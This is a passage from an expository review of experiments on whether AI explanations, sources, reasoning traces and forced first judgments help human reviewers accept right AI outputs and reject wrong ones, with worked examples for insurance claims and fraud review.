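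Explanations do not always lower the threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to 16 groups that had seen explanations. The data covered 50,390 decisions from Bansal and colleagues' review experiments, Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and a study of dermatologists. In cases where the person would have disagreed with the AI, the analysis found no clear overall pattern in discrimination or threshold.

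The same researchers also examined ten datasets in which people received AI advice without explanations. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Given how often each kind of disagreement arose, people wrongly rejected the AI's answer in about 14 percent of all cases and wrongly switched to it in about 3 percent. A lower threshold for accepting the AI's answer could be an improvement for people like these.

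### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on large language models. It includes 370 effect sizes from only 106 experiments in 74 papers, because many experiments had several groups. Effects from the same experiment share a task and often participants, so the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for this.

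Hedges' *g* measures an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about overreliance than it may seem, because it measured how well people and AI performed together and did not separate acceptance of right outputs from acceptance of wrong ones. If explanations only made people agree more, the gains and losses could cancel out across experiments, and the average would be about the same as if explanations had no effect.

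The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered far more. Where people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. On photographs of birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

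### Persuasive prose

Language models can write a convincing paragraph for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive writing leads people to accept more of a model's predictions. Their 320 online participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that was right in roughly 70 percent of the cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The three styles differed only slightly in length and reading difficulty. Participants learned whether they had been right after each of their 20 decisions.

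The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), but the increase with persuasive explanations was not significant, and extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have even less effect. Some of the extremely persuasive explanations were exaggerated and manipulative, which may have put readers off.

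In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that the added reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. They take this as a sign that the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A lower threshold for accepting outputs could also produce this pattern on its own, as in the worked example. If 70 percent of outputs were right, the shift in that example would raise accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The results show that explanations can increase reliance without a measurable gain in accuracy, but they don't settle whether people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

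### Reasoning traces

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help people solve problems. In a preregistered experiment, 559 people in the United States solved ten LSAT-style problems with a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw the full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer, and the third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models scored exactly 5 out of 10, and they did not tell participants this.

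| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

The summaries raised trust but had no measurable effect on the number of problems people solved. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because both groups used the same model.

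People with full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, yet they thought they had done just as well and reported about the same workload. Their average was closer to 5, the score a person would get by copying every answer. In written comments, 35 percent of this group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28 percent of the summary group. These results suggest overreliance but do not establish it, because a total score cannot show whether people lost points by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. The full traces also came from a different, smaller model, and only that group had to press a button to see the answer.

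Fernandes and colleagues see their result as evidence against Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and benefit, because they take it to predict that explanations requiring more effort reduce overreliance. But the account predicts a benefit only when checking is easier than doing the task, and following every step of a long trace can take as much work as solving the problem. The account still does not explain why a trace would make people do worse.

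A smaller experiment does separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the reported acceptance rates.

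| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument in favor of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments and traces persuade people without informing them. The table does not support this for traces. People who saw them accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, as we would expect if traces helped them tell the two apart. But each group had only about 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, and the differences in d′ could be due to chance.

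Participants also rated how much each explanatory trace had helped them understand the AI's answer. They accepted 87 percent of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 36 percent of the others. The researchers' figures imply that the two groups differed much less in accuracy, since about 55 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second were right. Participants may have put too much weight on whether a trace seemed helpful, although some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

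### Why acceptance rises

An explanation can apparently raise acceptance even when it contains no useful information, as the randomly highlighted words did in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Fernandes and colleagues also cite work by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which empty justifications influenced people's trust. The reason is less certain.

One possible reason people accept wrong outputs is that they see an AI has given reasons and conclude that it must be good at the task. Palod and colleagues suggest that traces are convincing because they resemble the way a human expert works through a problem. The higher trust among people who saw GPT-5's summaries fits this idea. But none of these experiments varied how competent the AI appeared while keeping the rest of the explanation the same, so the idea remains a conjecture.

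Psychologists use the word *fluency* for how easily people can process something, and people may mistake an easy read for a sound argument or for their own understanding of the problem. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants who enjoyed using the system more also overestimated their scores more, even after allowing for trust, which they consider consistent with fluency. This account is also a conjecture, because participants gave these ratings after the task and the researchers did not vary how hard the explanations were to read. Marusich and colleagues did vary the style, but even their neutral explanations were probably easy to read.

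The evidence for anchoring is stronger, but it concerns the AI's answer more than its explanation, because experiments such as Swaroop and colleagues' presented the two together. Bansal and colleagues think explanations may strengthen anchoring, since highlights on a review make it almost impossible to read the text without taking in the AI's view, but they did not test this.

Reviewers can also read an explanation instead of checking the output. After thirty seconds with the explanation, they may feel that they have examined the case, though they have examined only the AI's account of it. The best evidence for this is indirect. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiment, a warning removed the harm done by the visible formula. Comments from participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also support this explanation. About 9 percent of those who saw explanations said they used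 them to skim the text faster, and 5 percent said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

An explanation can also make reviewers harder to mislead, as the maze experiments showed, but only if they notice something in it that differs between right and wrong outputs. Suppose 85 percent of an AI's outputs are right, so the odds that a given one is right are about 5.7 to 1. If the AI can write a convincing explanation for 90 percent of its right outputs and 90 percent of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation should leave those odds unchanged, and a reviewer who becomes more willing to accept the output because of it has made a mistake.

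Now suppose the AI can write a convincing explanation for only 45 percent of its wrong outputs. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds that the output is right, to about 11 to 1. An unconvincing one is much more informative, because it accompanies 10 percent of right outputs and 55 percent of wrong ones. It lowers the odds to about 1 to 1, which gives the reviewer good reason to reject or escalate the item. The reviewer loses this warning if the AI writes equally polished explanations for everything.

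In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people worked with an AI that was right about 66 percent of the time in every group. The groups differed only in how well the AI's confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After seeing the advice, people were 67 percent accurate when the scores were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 78 percent accurate when the scores separated the two almost perfectly. Confidence scores are not explanations, but a visible flaw in an explanation could also help people recognize a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

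The reader must also be able to recognize the flaw. Bansal and colleagues mention a readable model of pneumonia risk that treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's chance of dying. Medical experts could see this was suspicious, but they were examining the whole model. A reviewer with forty seconds to check one patient's case might not notice.

People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only 10 had groups that were told the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). When people had both explanations and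 feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30, from 24 effect sizes), although the 95 percent credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between them may explain the result. The result also reflects how well people and AI did together, not what the explanation added. Bansal and colleagues' participants got feedback on every review and beat the AI, but they did equally well without explanations. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not measurably improve accuracy. Feedback is perhaps most useful when an explanation contains a sign of error that people can learn to recognize, but reviewers who block payments may never get feedback.

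### Signs of trouble in a live review queue

None of these experiments followed reviewers in a working queue, so the signs below are inferences from their results. The first sign is that reviewers accept more outputs and a larger share of the accepted outputs are wrong. In the worked example, the reviewer accepts 74 percent of outputs without explanations and 85 percent with them, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong grows from 8.1 to 10.1 percent. A lower threshold for acceptance raises this share. If explanations had raised acceptance of right outputs to 90 percent but left acceptance of wrong ones at 40 percent, the share would have fallen to 7.3 percent.

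Auditors would have to check about 3,400 items accepted before the explanations appeared and another 3,400 accepted afterward to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small. Planting outputs that the organization knows to be wrong would require far fewer items. About 130 planted items in each period would give the same chance of detecting the fall in the share caught from 60 to 43 percent, if the results for different items are independent.

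The organization can also look at what reviewers do before deciding. If they open the order history or source document less often after the organization adds explanations, they may be reading the explanation instead of checking the output. Other warning signs are decisions made in less time than it takes to read the explanation, and notes that repeat its wording without adding anything from the case. If reviewers accept outputs with long, polished explanations more often, but audits find those outputs no more likely to be right, the length and polish are probably influencing them.

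Reviewers are unlikely to report this problem themselves. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who saw full traces solved fewer problems, but they trusted the AI more and noticed no extra work. Across all three groups, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more. A survey in which reviewers call explanations helpful is therefore weak evidence that they are catching errors.

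When two people review the same item, shared mistakes are another sign that an explanation is leading reviewers to accept wrong outputs. If each reviewer accepts 57 percent of wrong outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 32 percent of them. If both accept a much higher share, the second review adds less protection than it seems to. Some outputs are hard for everyone, so the fair comparison is with pairs in which only one reviewer saw the explanation.

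## Choosing what to show the reviewer

Highlighting part of a text can be enough to verify one AI answer but not another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads that sentence can see that the answer is right. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights a phrase praising the special effects. The critic may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review. Both examples come from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves a decision about a single case only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

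### Explanations that people can check

In the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, checking a highlighted path takes much less work than finding one. A person can accept the answers that pass the check and solve the other mazes themselves. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations let people see with certainty when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent with this AI, and someone who is 50 percent accurate alone would reach 55 percent. The gain is the AI's accuracy multiplied by the person's error rate, so perfect checking helps most when the person is often wrong.

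Fok and Weld tested the idea by sorting 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Four of the five successes with verifiable explanations came from answering questions and the fifth from mazes, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

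An explanation can help without allowing a complete check. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90 percent of a path to an exit would still make checking easy enough. But a small change to the question can remove the benefit. If people must say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little use, because they would still have to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three would help. They have not tested these predictions.

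A list of the facts that influenced an AI's answer seldom lets a reviewer check whether the answer is right. The list can look fine when the AI has reached a wrong answer for a plausible reason. If the AI has reached a right answer for a bad reason, a reviewer who notices may reject it or have to work out the case from scratch. Some outputs, such as a prediction that a defendant will be rearrested, can't be verified before the reviewer has to decide.

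On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer. A reviewer can use a justification that a language model invents afterward, provided they can check it, but not the true weights of a large linear model, because nobody can add them up in time. Rudin, by contrast, treats an explanation that may misdescribe the model as a reason for distrust. That concern matters more to a developer, who needs to know how the model will behave on other cases.

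### Can an explanation help if nobody can check it?

Guo and colleagues argue that the usefulness of an explanation depends on its verifiability only when the explanation directly reveals the answer. An explanation can also help by changing how people use what they already know. For example, a note that the model has no access to phone records can prompt a fraud analyst to call the cardholder.

Highlighting the facts behind the AI's answer can also help the reader described earlier who understands the case but often picks the wrong action. In Guo and colleagues' model, this reader estimates the chance that the AI is right, follows it with that probability, and otherwise makes their own error-prone choice. If the highlighted facts are ones the reader would have used, they may raise their estimate from 50 to 80 percent and so follow the AI more often, without verifying anything. This improves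 decisions only if the AI's reasons look sensible more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Part of the dispute is about what "verifiable" means. A person has to compare a highlighted path with the walls of the maze to tell whether the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld still count the path as verifiable, and they accept explanations that only make checking easier, so their idea of verifiability is broader than the one Guo and colleagues criticize.

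The two papers also measure success differently. Suppose an AI is 80 percent accurate alone, and an explanation raises the accuracy of a reviewer working with it from 60 to 70 percent. Guo and colleagues would count this as a gain because the reviewer decides better with the explanation than without it. Fok and Weld would not, because the reviewer and the AI together are still less accurate than the AI alone.

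Fok and Weld disagree with Guo and colleagues about explanations that contain nothing to check in the present case and only suggest how far to trust the AI or where to look. Fok and Weld think these rarely improve decisions beyond what people achieve with the AI's answer and its track record, while Guo and colleagues think they can. Two results described earlier give Guo and colleagues some support. A warning that an apartment was unusual helped people correct the model's price, and people were more accurate when confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Neither result settles the question, because the warning pointed to something people could see for themselves, and Fok and Weld treat confidence scores as part of the baseline that explanations have to beat.

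When choosing an explanation, it seems reasonable to look first for one the reviewer can verify, though a quick warning or a reliable score can be worth showing even if the reviewer can't verify it. The table compares seven options. The times are rough estimates for a short text case, and the entries in the second column are also judgments.

| What the reviewer sees | What they can check | Time it takes | Results in experiments |
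|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Nothing about the case itself | A glance | Useful if the score is lower when the AI is wrong |
| Highlighted evidence | Whether the marked parts support the output | A few seconds | Often no gain, unless the marked part settles the question |
| Sources | Whether an outside document supports the output | About a minute to open and read | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
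| Argument for the output | Whether the argument has a visible flaw | About ten seconds for a short paragraph | People often accepted more right and wrong answers |
| Arguments on both sides | Which argument holds up better | Twice as long as one argument | People accepted fewer wrong answers in one small experiment |
| Reasoning trace | Each step, if they can follow it | Up to as long as doing the task | Mixed |
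| The AI's answer after a first judgment | Whether the AI agrees with them, and why | 15 to 30 seconds | People accepted fewer wrong answers, with no overall gain in accuracy |

### Sources, background and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 American adults answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional AI assistant answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The researchers had prepared these texts with language models from 2024. The last column of the table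 is calculated from the reported rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which happened because the questions had tempting wrong answers. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference in effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, sources added an average of 11 seconds to questions with right answers and 30 seconds to those with wrong ones. People may have spent the extra time resolving conflicts between the answer and the linked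 pages.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who opened at least one link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also took longer, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. All the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more believable, so Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken links could make wrong answers more convincing.

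Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a careless contradiction would also lead people to reject right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them.

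Sources can supply a fact the reviewer lacks, which highlighting cannot do. In *Background Explanations Reduce Users' Over-reliance on AI* (2023), Goyal, Briakou and colleagues gave 95 people a question, a Wikipedia paragraph and an answer from a small language model of the time. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The model's answer was Alicia Vikander, who is Swedish, but the paragraph about the film did not mention her nationality.

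Highlighting the relevant sentences had no significant effect on how often people accepted the AI's answers. Adding a second paragraph with the missing background cut acceptance of wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent, while acceptance of right answers stayed at 88 percent. But the background also made people more confident in their wrong judgments. The researchers took the background from their question dataset, which marks the paragraphs needed to answer each question. The result therefore applies to accurate background, and software that has to find it automatically may do less well.

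### Arguments on both sides

If a reviewer sees only an argument for the output, they have to think of the objections themselves. In an experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues gave some participants arguments or reasoning traces and showed another group arguments both for and against each answer. That group accepted 67.7 percent of right answers and 46.9 percent of wrong ones, compared with 60.4 and 54.2 percent among people who saw only the answers.

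The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support "only". People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning also accepted more right answers (66.0 percent) and fewer wrong ones (51.0 percent) than those who saw just the answer. Full traces and two-sided arguments gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4 percent, and about the same d′ (0.57 and 0.54). People accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided arguments, but with only about 25 people in each group, even that difference could be due to chance.

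If these rates are right, the choice between traces and two-sided arguments depends on how many outputs are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong. For every 100 outputs, reviewers shown two-sided arguments would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong ones than reviewers shown traces, but reject about 6.6 more right ones. Two-sided arguments would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong output were more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. If half the outputs were wrong, two-sided arguments would be better even if accepting a wrong output were only slightly worse than rejecting a right one.

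The benefit may also depend on what the reviewer knows. When participants said they might solve a problem given more time, they were 64 percent accurate with two-sided arguments and 47 percent with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the answer, they were 62 percent accurate with the arguments and 80 percent with the answer alone. These groups were small, but the results suggest that an objection can make someone who was right doubt their answer.

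Showing both sides does not always help. Bansal and colleagues showed one group highlighted evidence for both possible verdicts on a review. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, this made no difference to accuracy on book reviews and lowered it by 2 percentage points on beer reviews. An objection may be more useful if it gives the reader something specific to check. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers lists measures that reduce overreliance, including explanations designed for checking and self-critiques, in which an AI criticizes its own answer.

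### Steps, plans and graphs

People do not always prefer the reasoning trace format that best helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They used GPT-5 to write solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, then changed one step in some solutions to introduce an error. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

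| Format | Chosen as favorite | Correct solutions flagged as wrong | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts, with a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

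People's favorite format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors, and plain steps were the best. But the favorite beat plain steps by only two votes, and people rated plain steps the easiest to understand and the most reliable. Their preferences therefore conflicted with their performance less than the first column suggests.

Each person judged each format once for errors, so each rate in the last two columns is based on about 25 judgments. The large gap in locating errors between plain steps and plans is unlikely to be due to chance, although the formats also differed in length and wording. The differences in false alarms amount to only a few people. Reviewers who raise false alarms block or escalate correct outputs, so an organization would need more data on false alarms before choosing a format.

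A graph can show which statements support or contradict a conclusion. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs with ordinary text containing the same reasoning. Each of 204 online participants attempted 15 puzzles, either verbal (logic) or visual (patterns of shapes). For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read reasoning written by GPT-5.4, and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

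| Effect of graphs, compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

All four differences were statistically significant. On verbal puzzles, graphs also made people 14.4 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers, with most of the benefit on hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, graphs made people 18.6 points more likely to reject right answers. In each case, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions.

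Wang and colleagues think the graphs helped on verbal puzzles because each box held one logical step that people could check. On visual puzzles, people had to put the shapes into words to compare them with the graph. Participants asked for marks on the images themselves, which would have made the reasoning easier to check. This result fits Fok and Weld's argument, which depends on how easily people can compare the explanation with the case, whatever the format.

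A format can also be easy to understand without helping people find mistakes. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read the reasoning of four language models as a graph, a vote or a debate. They correctly answered 82, 82 and 79 percent of questions about what the models had argued, with no significant differences. Those questions did not measure which format would best help a reviewer reject a wrong argument.

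### Asking for a first judgment

An organization can also change when reviewers see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people have to think before accepting advice. They showed 199 American adults photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

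With the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and sometimes its confidence. With the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. Other participants had no AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Design | Right choice, all meals | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
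|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Ordinary | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with forced thinking. If forced thinking had only made people harder to convince, the second figure should have been about 57 percent. Forced thinking therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at telling the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones, although this is a rough calculation from rounded averages.

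The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making a decision first works better than waiting. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. In general, people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

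According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, the people who gained most from being forced to think had a high "need for cognition", a tendency to enjoy demanding thought. The article describes a similar finding from an experiment with 1,000 students using ChatGPT. In Wang and colleagues' verbal puzzles, graphs also mainly helped people with a high need for cognition.

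Requiring reviewers to judge first may therefore do little for those who prefer not to think hard. But Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who usually overrelied on the AI did better on hard cases when they chose first. An organization would have to find out which pattern its reviewers follow.

### One refused claim, three displays

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to decide claims. The model drafts a letter refusing to pay $8,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe, because the policy excludes leaks that last more than 14 days. A filter flags every refusal above $5,000. The file contains a plumber's report that dates the leak to March 3, the customer's call on March 9, and photographs of dark stains on the floorboards. The three displays below are judgments based on the experiments, and nobody has tested them.

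If the reviewer has forty seconds, the screen shows the proposed refusal in one line. Below it are the exact words of the exclusion and the plumber's sentence about March 3, next to the date of the call. A note gives the calculation: "Leak lasted 6 days. Exclusion applies after 14." The reviewer can read all this, about 60 words, in about 15 seconds and see that the stated reason contradicts the file. They can then block the letter or escalate it.

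The sources are on the screen because most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link. The software should copy the passages word for word, since a paraphrase could repeat the model's mistake. If it finds no passage to support the refusal, it should display "No supporting passage found" instead of leaving a blank space. The screen leaves out the model's argument and reasoning trace because the reviewer has no time to test them, and a fluent argument about the stains could hide a simple error in the dates.

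A senior claims handler has ten minutes to review the model's decision on a claim. She first sees the policy, the report, the call record and the photographs without that decision, and has four minutes to record a provisional decision and one reason for it. The screen then shows the model's refusal and the best argument on each side, each in at most two sentences. The argument for refusing is that stains this dark can take weeks to form, and the argument for paying is that the plumber examined the pipe and dated the leak to March 3. Each argument links to the page or photograph it relies on.

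She can use the remaining time to phone the plumber and ask whether the stains could be older than the leak. The two arguments help her see which fact to check. If the documents had already answered the question, she could skip the arguments, since people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who said they knew the answer did worse when they were given such arguments.

The insurer is holding this letter and 200 other refusals based on the same exclusion, and a specialist has one day to decide which to release. She needs a table of all the refusals, because an explanation of one letter is little help. The table should give the start and end dates of each leak, with a link to the document that gives them, so that she can find every refusal for a leak of 14 days or less. For a sample of the letters, she can also read the model's reasoning as plain numbered steps, the format in which Lim and colleagues'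 participants located the most errors.

She treats the steps as leads to test, because a written trace may not describe how the model reached its decision. She changes the plumber's date in copies of the file and runs the model several times on each version. If it refuses the claim whether the leak lasted 2 days or 40, it is probably ignoring the dates, and she should keep holding all the letters until someone has checked each one. If it approves claims for short leaks and refuses those for long ones, it may have misread something particular to this claim, such as the stains. She can then block this letter and release the refusals where the documents clearly show a leak of more than 14 days.

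## Testing an explanation on real reviewers

To learn whether the three screens for the refused claim help, an insurer has to try them on its own reviewers. Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom run such tests, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates. Even a test on professionals can give the wrong answer if it differs from their usual work. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts, at the online merchant described earlier, reached different conclusions about the same kinds of explanation.

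### One review queue, two experiments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts real orders that were hard for the merchant's model to classify. The researchers chose the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent. The analysts could accept or decline each order but not escalate it. They reviewed 200 orders with only the order details, then 200 with the model's risk score as well, then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three feature-attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, with 300 orders for each. Every explanation listed the six facts that had affected the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

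| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

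With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 percent, about the level of chance. The explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. The drop was statistically significant by the researchers' standard (p = 0.08, threshold 0.10), but the recovery was not. SHAP's gain of 8.7 points is about 1.9 times its standard error, which would be suggestive for a single comparison but is weaker evidence for the best of three.

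Amarasinghe and colleagues then brought back the same analysts for a test closer to their ordinary work. Fifteen percent of the orders were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could escalate. The trial compared seven conditions, or arms, with 500 orders each. Two arms were placebos: one listed facts picked at random from those available to the model, and the other listed facts that were true but irrelevant, such as whether the price contained a 4. If real explanations help no more than these placebos, any benefit they have does not come from their content.

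The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant three times its value, counting the goods, the surcharges and the further fraud that lax review attracts. Blocking a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value. The merchant has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing a customer whose future orders are worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). A legitimate order that goes through is worth four times its value, including that future business. The measure is therefore:

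lost revenue = (3 × value of approved fraud + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate orders) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of which are fraudulent. The analyst approves 8 of the fraudulent orders and blocks 10 legitimate ones. The merchant loses $3,200 of a possible $34,000, or 9.4 percent, and the analyst is 82 percent accurate. If the analyst had approved every order, accuracy would be 85 percent, but the merchant would lose 13.2 percent.

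| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
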